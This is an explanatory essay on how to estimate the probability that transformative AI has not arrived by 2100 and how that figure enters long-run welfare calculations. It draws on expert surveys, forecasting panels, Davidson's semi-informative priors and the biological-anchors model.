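# The chance that advanced AI does not arrive before 2100, and its use in estimates of long-run value

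## What a long-run value estimate is and where AI timelines enter it

A long-run value estimate is a calculation of how much good or harm an action taken now does over the following centuries. Foundations make these estimates when they choose between, say, funding scientific research and giving cash to poor families. Climate economists make them when they ask how much people today should spend to limit warming for later generations.

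Projections of income, health and population mostly extend past trends. Advanced AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution could break those trends in either direction, so anyone estimating value beyond the next few decades has to judge whether it will arrive. The usual measure is the probability that it does not arrive before 2100, and published values range from about 20% to about 80%.

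### Adding up welfare

The standard recipe multiplies three quantities for each future year and adds up the results. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, gives the version that most of the economics literature uses. In yearly steps it reads:

V = sum over all years t of Δ(t) × N(t) × u(t)

Here N(t) is the number of people alive in year t, u(t) is the welfare of a representative person in that year, and Δ(t) is the weight of welfare in year t relative to welfare now. The value of an action is V for the world with the action minus V for the world without it.

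The formula makes some large simplifications. It treats everyone alive in a given year as equally well off, which Greaves describes as far from innocuous. It takes the size of the population as given. It also adds welfare across people, so that a unit of welfare counts the same whoever gets it. Prioritarians reject this because they hold that gains to the badly off matter more.

An estimate of long-run value needs a scale for welfare. *Social Returns to Productivity Growth* (Davidson 2022), written for the US grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), assumes that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so a 10% raise does the same good at every income level. For example, $50 is worth as much to someone living on $500 a year as $5,000 is to someone living on $50,000. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) adds health to the same scale,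 counting a healthy year of life at today's income as 2 and a year in which the person is dead as 0. Doubling someone's income for a year adds about 0.7, roughly a third of the value of a healthy year.

Nobody knows N(t) or u(t) for the year 2150, so V has to be an expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a grant with a one-in-ten chance of producing 1,000 healthy years of life, and otherwise none, has an expected value of 100 healthy years, even though it can't produce exactly 100.

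### Why later years count for less, if they do

Most disagreement is about the weight Δ(t). Economists give future benefits less weight for several unrelated reasons and call all of this "discounting".

One reason for discounting is that later people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, distinguishes this from any ethical preference for earlier welfare. The logarithm in the recipe above already accounts for later people being richer, so discounting the resulting welfare for the same reason would count the effect twice.

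Pure time preference is the ethical preference: counting a unit of welfare for less simply because it comes later. Small rates of it have drastic effects over long periods. At 3% a year, one person's suffering today weighs as much as the same suffering for about 7 trillion people in 1,000 years. (80,000 Hours' *Longtermism*, an essay from a careers-advice charity, puts the figure at 16 trillion, which is close to what one gets by taking 3% off each year instead of dividing by 1.03.)

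Greaves collects the arguments for and against pure time preference. One argument against it is impartiality. Another is the case of a woman who could live either in this century or the next. Her life would go slightly better in the next century, and nobody else's welfare would change. The later life is then better for her and worse for nobody, yet a positive rate of time preference can rank it as the worse outcome. On the other side, the economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under some plausible-looking assumptions, a zero rate would oblige the present generation to save more than two thirds of its income for people who will be richer anyway. Critics reply that this is an objection to the duty to maximise total value, and that one can hold future welfare to be just as valuable without accepting that duty. Their reply seems right for present purposes, since an estimate of what an action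 is worth does not by itself determine how much anyone should sacrifice.

Even someone with no time preference should discount for uncertainty. A benefit planned for 2300 is worth less today if there may be nobody alive then to enjoy it. Davidson uses a rate of 0.2% a year to account for the risk of a major disruption, such as extinction, that would stop the benefits from occurring. At that rate, a benefit 100 years away keeps about 82% of its weight. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, also study extinction risk as a source of impatience. They separate it from each individual's risk of dying, which matters here because other people can still enjoy future benefits after one person dies.

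Clancy's rate is much higher, 2% a year, which leaves only 13% of the weight after a century. Most of the gap arises because Clancy's rate covers any change big enough to make past trends useless for forecasting. The arrival of transformative AI is the largest component of that rate, so discounting at 2% and also multiplying by the chance that AI does not arrive counts AI's arrival twice.

### Advanced AI, timelines and the year 2100

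Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* defines it more loosely as AI that brings about a "qualitatively different future", then narrows this to systems that can automate essentially all the human work that advances science and technology. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, so it is defined by its ability rather than its effect on the world.

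The thresholds behind these names vary a good deal. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) requires something like AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. A machine that outperforms people at everything but costs more than they do would not qualify. A stricter threshold makes it more likely that nothing meets it by a given date, but it also leaves room for more advanced AI in the futures where nothing does. It would therefore be a mistake to take a high probability from a strict definition and then project that future as though AI had made no progress.

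In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over arrival years. In 2021, Karnofsky estimated a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. People often shorten such a view to "AI around 2060". This leaves out the roughly one-third chance that transformative AI has not arrived by 2100, which is the part that matters for a long-run estimate.

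The year 2100 is an arbitrary cutoff that seems to have become standard because so many of the inputs stop there. Karnofsky asks about "this century". The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest from which Clancy takes several inputs, collected forecasts only through 2100, and Clancy doubts that one can safely extend them by hundreds of years. Davidson's population figures follow United Nations projections to 11 billion people in 2100 and stay flat after that. The convention is harmless as long as readers remember that it counts a world where AI arrives in 2101 as a world without AI.

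### The two-branch formula

Write q for the probability that AI meeting the chosen definition has not arrived by 2100. All possible futures then fall into a no-AI branch and an AI branch, and the expected value of an action is:

value = q × V(no AI) + (1 − q) × V(AI)

Each V is the expected value of the action across the futures in that branch. The formula is just the definition of expected value with the outcomes sorted into two groups, so someone who expects AI next year and someone who thinks it will never arrive can both use it, though they will disagree about q and perhaps about the Vs.

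It does require that the action not change q. If a programme brings AI forward, the estimator has to value the whole future with and without the programme, using a different q each time, and the change in q may outweigh every other effect. Davidson thinks the returns to research could be far more than a hundred times larger if research today hastens a technology that massively speeds up growth.

Clancy uses a related formula that works year by year. It weights welfare in year t by p^t on the familiar path and by 1 − p^t in every other kind of future (AI-driven growth, but also nuclear war or extinction), where p is the yearly chance that past trends remain a guide. Clancy then assumes that the policy under study changes neither p nor what happens after the break, so the second term cancels in the subtraction. In the two-branch formula, this is equivalent to assuming that the action makes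 no difference once AI has arrived, though people's lives after that point may still be worth a great deal.

This example, adapted from one of Davidson's, applies the formula. Suppose a programme permanently raises everyone's income by 0.01%, in a world with a steady 8 billion people and no discounting. With logarithmic welfare, a 0.01% increase for 1,000 people does as much good as a 10% increase for one person. If a "raise" is one person having 10% more income for one year, each year of the programme's effect is worth 8 million raises. Davidson stops counting after 50 years, which gives 400 million raises.

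In the no-AI branch, if the gain lasts 200 years, the programme is worth 1,600 million raises. In the AI branch, if AI arrives after 25 years, the gain ends then because the machines would have found the same improvements anyway, and the programme is worth 200 million. If q is 50%, the expected value is 0.5 × 1,600 + 0.5 × 200 = 900 million raises. It is 480 million if q is 20% and 1,320 million if q is 80%, so the estimate varies by a factor of 2.75 across the published range of q.

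The estimate depends on q only because of what the example assumes about the AI branch. If AI instead multiplied everyone's income by the same factor whether or not the programme happened, the 0.01% advantage would remain, both branches would be worth 1,600 million, and q would make no difference.

The 2100 cut-off can also distort the estimate. The example gave the no-AI branch 200 years of benefit, but that branch only requires AI to be absent until 2100. If AI arrives in 2126 in half of those futures and ends the benefit then, V(no AI) drops to 1,200 million, and the estimate at q = 50% falls from 900 million to 700 million.

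Assuming that the gain lasts "for good" also overstates the benefit. In Davidson's fuller model, the percentage gain shrinks towards zero because extra research today uses up the easier discoveries that later researchers would have made. Most of the benefit in that model falls within the first 100 years.

### Three meanings of "default path"

Estimating V(no AI) requires a default path for human welfare, the course it takes when nothing special intervenes. "Default path" can mean at least three things, all of which appear in Davidson's report.

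It can mean the most likely path. In Davidson's "mainline scenario", population levels off and productivity growth fades towards zero in the very long run. Davidson calls this arguably the most popular model of the future, but grants that other models are plausible.

A long-run value estimate can also be the average over all the paths one takes seriously, weighted by their probabilities. This average may differ a lot from the value on the most likely path. In one of Davidson's alternative scenarios, research is worth about 0.4 times the mainline figure, and in others up to about 7 times that figure, or much more in some versions. If the mainline has a probability of 80% and the 0.4 and 7 cases have 10% each (weights chosen only for illustration), the average is 1.54 times the mainline figure. Davidson agrees that averaging would probably raise the result but leaves it out of the headline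 number, partly because that number also omits scenarios in which research does great harm.

The estimate has to average welfare across possible outcomes, and averaging income first gives a different answer. Suppose welfare is logarithmic in income, and income is equally likely to stay the same or grow a hundredfold. Average income is then 50.5 times today's, but average welfare is that of a person with 10 times today's income.

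Finally, the default path can be the baseline, the world whose value a modeller subtracts from that of the alternative. Davidson compares a world with slightly more research for one year against a world in which "we do nothing". Clancy compares a status quo, where income and health follow their historic trends, with a world where science stops for a year. Such a baseline need not be a forecast. Under Clancy's own 2% yearly chance of a break, the probability that past trends still hold falls below 50% after about 35 years.

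The two-branch formula requires the probability-weighted average value within each branch. The value of the most likely path can approximate that average when the alternatives differ little from it or roughly balance out, but it is misleading when a few unlikely paths account for much of the value. A baseline specifies the world the action is compared with but doesn't give that world's probability.

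The estimator starts with q and converts it into a chance of arrival for each year. They then project income and health without advanced AI and assign a value to the branch with it. Finally, they compute the sum and repeat it with different inputs to see which ones change the answer.

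## Reading the probability from surveys and forecasters

The quickest way to estimate q, the chance that advanced AI has not arrived by 2100, is to ask people who have thought about it. For more than a decade, researchers have asked AI scientists, economists and people with strong forecasting records. Most answers since 2022 imply a q between about 13% and 55%, and differences in how the question was worded account for much of that range.

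### The LEAP panel

The most direct recent figure comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry who answer regular surveys about AI. A separate group of superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, answers the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

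The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year in which they expect this to happen, if it does.

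The median expert gave an 80% chance that advanced AI arrives before 2100, which makes q 20%. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The question about the year assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, so each of those percentages has to be multiplied by the 80% chance that it does. That gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100 (yearly chances of roughly 2% to 3%). The experts therefore give AGI an even chance of arriving by around 2057, not 2050. This is approximate, since the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

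The definition also leaves out physical work, so a system could meet it while people still did all the nursing and building. AI could also transform the world without meeting the definition. In the same wave, experts gave on average a 24% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be comparable to that of agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will be comparable to the rise of humans. Those add up to 35%, compared with about 20% for AGI by 2039. The size of the gap means little because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians, but some panelists seem to expect enormous effects from systems that fall short of this AGI. Someone who defines the AI branch by its effects on the world should probably use a q below 20%.

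The institute reports the 80% but not how much respondents' answers varied. Answers to other LEAP questions suggest that they could have varied widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 2025 question on whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. The top quarter of experts put this at 81% or more and the bottom quarter at 30% or less. The range from 2039 to 2065 seems to describe only a typical expert's uncertainty. If so, and if experts disagree as widely about AGI, the panel as a whole is less sure than that range suggests.

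Panelists may also be too cautious about the near term. The median expert forecast that, by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% success would be those that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. This is a reason to move some probability to earlier years, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AGI will arrive before 2100.

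The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later wave that turned to catastrophes, cybercrime and authoritarianism. The spring 2026 answers therefore seem to be the panel's latest on whether advanced AI will arrive before 2100.

### When a panel decides whether AGI exists

Strictly speaking, the 80% is the chance that a majority of panelists will agree that AGI exists. The institute has had trouble with this kind of question before. In LEAP's first wave, in 2025, it described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario, and the institute's report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

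titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, took up an objection by another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, and argued that the report had run together three different quantities. One is the probability that progress will be rapid. Another is the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and the last is the share of panelists who will choose it.

Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. The expert sees a 90% chance that the panel will declare progress "rapid" if it happens, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. A forecast of vote shares is even further from a probability, because the best answer depends on the scoring rule. If the institute scores squared errors, the best answer is a weighted average of the shares the expert expects in each case. If it scores absolute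 errors, the best answer is the share the expert expects in the more likely case.

The institute's team corrected the wording, and the report now gives the 23% as a share of panelists. They defended the format by saying that it allows scoring. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, but anyone can count the panel's votes. They also trusted the panel's verdict more than any single expert's, and said that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, but thought this result would stay hard to interpret because nobody knows which question the respondents believed they were answering. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

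Most of this criticism doesn't apply to the 2100 question, which asked for a probability rather than a forecast of a vote share. The question also gave no scenarios to choose from, so it avoids Bouchard's separate complaint that even the "slow" scenario assumed a great deal of progress and might have pushed answers upwards. The criticism that still applies is that AGI existing is different from the panel agreeing that it exists.

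The size of that difference is easy to estimate. Write a for the probability that AGI meeting the definition exists before 2100, h for the chance that the panel agrees if it does, and f for the chance that the panel agrees although no system meets the definition. Then:

0.80 = a × h + (1 − a) × f

If h is 90% and f is 5%, a is 88% and q is 12%. If instead the panel never misses a real AGI but has a 20% chance of wrongly declaring one, a is 75% and q is 25%. Over such a long period, a false declaration seems more likely than a miss, because the panel would have decades in which to declare AGI too early and would find it hard to overlook a real one for that long. The correction therefore probably raises q a little above 20%.

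In an online poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026, 22.3% said that AGI was already here and 3.9% said that it can't be built, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. The poll was small and informal, and it defined AGI more loosely than LEAP does, as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Still, on a panel with the same mix of views, only another 28% of members would have to agree that AGI exists to form a majority.

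Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the probability that one person, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median was 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, and the experts' was 3%, 45.5% and 85%. The 2100 medians make q about 25% for the superforecasters and 15% for the experts. Only about 30 superforecasters and at most 15 experts answered.

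Their track record doesn't help to choose between the two figures, because *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The superforecasters' answers weren't fully consistent either. When researchers fed some of their other forecasts into a model of how much computing power transformative AI needs, the model gave only a 61% chance that enough would be available by 2100, which implies a q of at least 39%.

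Between 2022 and 2026, superforecasters became much more confident that AGI would arrive by mid-century, but only slightly more confident that it would arrive by 2100. The 2022 group gave a 20.5% chance of AGI by 2050. The 2026 group's answers imply about 40% by 2047, but its figure for 2100 was only 5 points higher than the 2022 group's. The comparison is rough because the two questions used different definitions and different judges. Still, it makes sense that fast progress would mostly lead people who already expected AGI this century to expect it sooner, and would do less to persuade those who think a basic obstacle remains. An earlier median date therefore doesn't by itself justify a proportional cut in q.

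### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. It asks some of them when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. In every edition, the date for occupations has been decades later than the date for tasks. It shouldn't be later at all, since an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

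The first edition, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), surveyed 352 researchers, who gave a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks within 45 years and a 50% chance of their doing all occupations within 122 years. The 2023 edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers. AI Impacts published the latest edition in September 2026, using answers that 1,580 researchers gave in December 2024. Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results.

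| Year of survey | 50% chance of all tasks by | 50% chance of all occupations by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap has narrowed since 2022 but is still several decades long. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why it is so large, though the different definitions and wordings may contribute. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't mean that any individual researcher was inconsistent. In 2023, 774 people answered the question about occupations, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

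The choice of question strongly affects q. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and read further points off the published curves. The curve for all tasks reaches 80% in 2110, so q in 2100 is a little over 20%. The curve for all occupations reaches 50% only after 2100 and doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Interpolation gives a q of about 55%. In the December 2024 edition, the curve for occupations reaches 50% in 2098, so q is just under 50%. If the newer curve for tasks is shaped roughly like the old one, its q is still about 20%.

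Adamczewski recommends pooling the two sets of answers, partly because the earlier date for tasks has had far more publicity and readers tend to see only that one. The pooled median forecast is 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, so q is again slightly above 20%. Pooling seems reasonable if the gap comes from the wording, since neither wording is then a better guide to what researchers believe. But if the researchers who answered about occupations were considering something that the word "task" leaves out, the pooled forecast doesn't describe any particular event, and the estimator should use the question that fits the AI branch.

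The way AI Impacts asks for dates also affects the answers. Half of the respondents get a number of years and give a probability, and the other half do the reverse. For all tasks in 2023, the median respondent in the first group gave a 50% chance within 40 years, while the median respondent in the second group gave 20 years for a 50% chance.

None of these respondents gave a probability for 2100. In 2023 the questions with fixed years stopped at 40 years for tasks and 50 years for occupations, while 2100 was 77 years away. The figures for 2100 come from curves that the analysts fitted to each person's three answers, and these curves can be far off in the tail. In one example from Adamczewski, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of no arrival from 10% to 0.02%. More flexible curves fit such answers exactly but changed the combined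 result very little.

### What a median leaves out

The pooled median is 80% by 2103, but the researchers are deeply split. In Adamczewski's analysis, a quarter of them gave 25% or less for that date and another quarter gave practically 100%. Their answers about occupations for 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty, with few in between. Their answers about tasks are less polarised.

In the two-branch formula, the value of an action is a linear function of q. An estimator who treats each researcher's view as equally likely to be right can therefore use the average q and get the same result as working out the value under each view and averaging. The median can be quite different from the average. For 2103, the median q is 20%, but the quartiles alone imply that the average is between about 24% and 49%.

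If five forecasters give values of q of 0%, 5%, 20%, 60% and 90%, the median is 20% and the average is 35%. In the earlier example of a programme that raises everyone's income by 0.01%, the median gives 480 million raises and the average gives 690 million. The estimator can still prefer the median if the extreme answers look careless, and some probably are. Adamczewski uses the median mainly for convenience and has very low confidence that it improves on the average.

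Survey results also depend on who answers, and the biases may point in opposite directions. Surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out. But AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and Portfolio notes that leading AI companies now publish fewer of these, so their staff are probably under-represented. Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, but this doesn't show how people who never started would have answered.

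An older survey of a different group puts q below 10%. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed 170 people working in AI, whose median answer was a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2075. Only 29 of the 170 came from a list of the most cited AI authors, and the respondents who worked specifically on AGI typically gave earlier dates than the others.

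### Broad distributions

In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the disagreement itself should shape everyone's forecast, and that most people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Someone with a narrow range has to assume that equally well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to have a better understanding. Ord thinks this assumption is unjustified, especially because these people bring evidence from different fields that no one person can judge.

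He also points out that the experts' own distributions are broad. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for short timelines. His most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, and his median is 2030, but he still gives a 10% chance that it takes more than about 25 years.

Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. That leaves a 10% chance that it arrives after about 2126, so his q for 2100 must be above 10%. Common ways of interpolating between 2038 and 2126 put it between 13% and 16%.

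His argument is a good reason to distrust a q near zero, but it doesn't determine how large q should be. That depends on which sceptics one counts as well informed and how much weight one gives them. Ord suggests that mixing the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil would be a reasonable approach. All three were forecasting when AI could do 99% of remote jobs. Their medians differ a great deal, but none of them is known for thinking that this may never happen. Including someone who does think so would give the mixture a much fatter tail.

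Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts anyone can enter, gives much earlier dates. On 26 October 2026 the median for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the forecast running from March 2028 to October 2036. For a "weakly general" system the median was 3 September 2027, with a range from September 2026 to November 2029. About 1,900 and 1,800 people respectively had entered forecasts. Each question resolves when someone has devised, tested and publicly announced a system that qualifies. This leaves less to a panel's later opinion, but makes the date depend on which tests the question lists. The Metaculus figures give only an upper limit of 25% for q, because a quarter of the forecast lies after October 2036 and the headline numbers don't show how much of that lies after 2100.

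### Choosing among the estimates

| Who answered | When | What has to happen | Chance that it hasn't by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 people working in AI | Before 2015 | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical person | Below 10% |
| Toby Ord | March 2026 | AI could take over the world and doubles the rate of progress | 13–16% (interpolated) |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 15% |
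| LEAP experts and superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists | 20% |
| AI authors | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | A little over 20% |
| Metaculus users | October 2026 | Someone announces a general AI system | Below 25% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 25% |
| AI authors | December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | Just under 50% |
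| AI authors | 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | About 55% (interpolated) |

An estimator should start by looking in the third column for the event that would change the value of the action. If a research grant loses its value once machines can make the same discoveries, Ord's definition and LEAP's are the closest matches, and a q of 15% to 25% is reasonable. If the action is a training scheme for manual workers, AGI as LEAP defines it could arrive without much effect on the scheme. The questions about all tasks and all occupations fit better because they include physical work, but the range for q is then wide, from 20% to 55%.

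The rows also rest on different assumptions about catastrophes. The AI Impacts figure for all tasks is conditional on science continuing undisrupted, so it leaves out futures in which a war or a pandemic stops AI research. LEAP's question has no such condition, so its 20% should already include those futures. Anyone who uses LEAP's figure and then discounts for the risk of major disruption, as Davidson does at 0.2% a year, counts some of them twice.

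None of these groups' estimates of q is close to 80%, the top of the published range. That figure corresponds to Davidson's 20% chance of arrival by 2100, which is based on models and arguments instead of a poll.

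## Building the probability from models and arguments

Unlike a survey median, a model has explicit assumptions, so an estimator can change the ones that look wrong and see how q changes. But estimates of q vary even more across the published models than across the surveys. Taken at face value, the models' estimates range from 11% to 95%, mostly because the models use different amounts of evidence about AI.

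### A prior based on years of trying

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson derives a 20% chance of AGI by 2100 from a thought experiment about someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Since then, this person has heard only how much effort goes into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI yet. AGI here means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost.

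The simplest way to estimate the probability of AGI from past failures is Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and that this chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After n years of failure, the probability of success in the next year is then 1/(n + 2). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, so the chance for 2021 was 1 in 66. Extending the calculation to later years gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 and 55% by 2100.

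Davidson rejects this answer because the same rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within a decade. Hard research projects almost never succeed that fast. The repair is to replace Laplace's assumption with two inputs. The first-trial probability, f, is the chance of success in the first year. The number of "virtual successes", v, controls how fast that chance falls as failures accumulate. After n failures:

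chance of AGI next year = 1 / (1/f + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where f is 1/2 and v is 1. A larger v means more confidence in the starting value, so each failure lowers the estimate less. Epoch AI's explainer *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example where f is 1/100. After 100 failures, the yearly chance is 1/200 if v is 1 but 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson prefers a v between 0.5 and 1.

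With f = 1/300 and v = 1, the chance for 2021 is 1/(300 + 64), or 1 in 364. The chance of failing that year is 363/364, the chance of then failing in 2022 is 364/365, and so on up to 442/443 for 2100. The product of these fractions is q. Everything cancels except 363/443, so q is 82% and the chance of AGI by 2100 is 18%. With v = 0.5, that chance would be about 15%.

The choice of f matters much more. In this table, the 2036 figures are Davidson's, and the 2100 figures follow from the same formula with v = 1.

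| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 7% | 93% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 18% | 82% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 33% | 67% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 55% | 45% |

(Epoch AI's explainer gives Davidson's preferred first-trial probability as 4%. That is the result for 2036, not the input.)

Davidson settles on 1/300 by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to do. He most trusts the comparison with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. After allowing for the failures missing from such a list, he estimates a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to 1/300. Technologies that transformed work and society have been rare enough to suggest an upper limit of about 1/130. About 1 in 170 notable mathematical conjectures is solved each year, though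 Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and says that reasonable estimates could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

### From 18% to 20%

Calendar years are a poor measure of research effort, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore runs two other versions, in which a trial is a 1% increase in either the total researcher-years spent on AI or the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. Both quantities have been growing fast, so the coming decades contain many more trials. The central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% with calendar years to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power.

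The final estimate starts with 30% weight on each version and 10% on AGI being impossible, and the weights then change as years pass without AGI. For example, suppose two rules started with equal weight, and one gave an 80% chance of AGI by 2020 while the other gave 1%. Since AGI didn't arrive by then, the weight on the first rule should fall to about 17%. The resulting probability of AGI is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

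The published range for the probability that advanced AI arrives by 2100 is 5% to 35%. The low end combines a first-trial probability of 1/1000 with 20% initial weight on impossibility and no weight on computing power. The high end uses a first-trial probability of 1/100, puts most of the weight on researchers and computing power, and mostly starts counting around 2000, which excludes most of the failures. Davidson regards both ends as quite extreme because each combines several pessimistic or several optimistic inputs.

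The estimate also needs updating for the years since 2020. Davidson found that if AGI has not been built by 2025, the chance of building it by 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%. The same adjustment lowers the chance of building it by 2100 from 20% to roughly 17%.

### Objections to the prior

The simple model assumes that the chance of success was the same every year, but AGI probably needs many advances that build on one another, so it was much less likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1990. Davidson tested models in which several steps have to happen in order, keeping the chance of success in the first 100 years the same. After about 50 years, their yearly chances were within a factor of two of the simple model's. They were this close because the models include no information about how many steps remain, and so allow for the possibility that only one does. Someone who knows that several hard steps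 remain should assign a lower chance, at least for the near term.

Another worry is that the method would give absurdly high chances to anything people have tried and failed to do, such as turning lead into gold. Davidson replies that alchemy would get different inputs, because it started much earlier, has far fewer people working on it now and is more likely to be impossible. That is fair, but it shows that the answer depends much more on the inputs than on the formula. Davidson had not checked the method against history, though he suggested doing so with a list of the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important.

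The method is also too imprecise to distinguish a slightly easier version of AGI from a slightly harder one. This makes estimation harder, since survey answers vary so much with the definition.

The prior's most serious limitation, which is deliberate, is that it excludes all evidence about what AI systems can do. It would give the same number whether the best program in 2020 played poor chess or wrote good novels. Davidson presents the 20% as a starting point to update with other evidence, so an estimator who uses 80% as the final value of q leaves out everything AI has achieved.

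### Models built on computing power

Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, written for Open Philanthropy in 2020, uses much more of that evidence. Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), reduces the method to two questions, how fast the industry is gaining access to computing power and how much computing power AGI would take. The report measures computation in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOPs.

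The anchors are biological processes that produced general intelligence. A human brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years, on the estimates that Davidson uses. All the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed perhaps 10^41. These figures differ by a factor of 10^17, so they can't give a precise date. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms of the method but still finds it useful for setting limits.

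A rough calculation shows how the upper limit affects q. Going from GPT-3 to the evolution figure would take about 17.5 factors of ten in computing power. If algorithms improve by 30% a year in Cotra's sense, so that each year's methods get 1.3 times as much from the same hardware, 80 years of progress would supply 9 of them. Raising the cost of the largest training run from GPT-3's $4.6 million to $100 billion would supply another 4. For the remaining 4, hardware would have to become about 10,000 times cheaper per operation. Its price fell by 11 factors of ten between 1956 and 2020. So even a very high requirement might be met by 2100, if progress in algorithms lasts that long.

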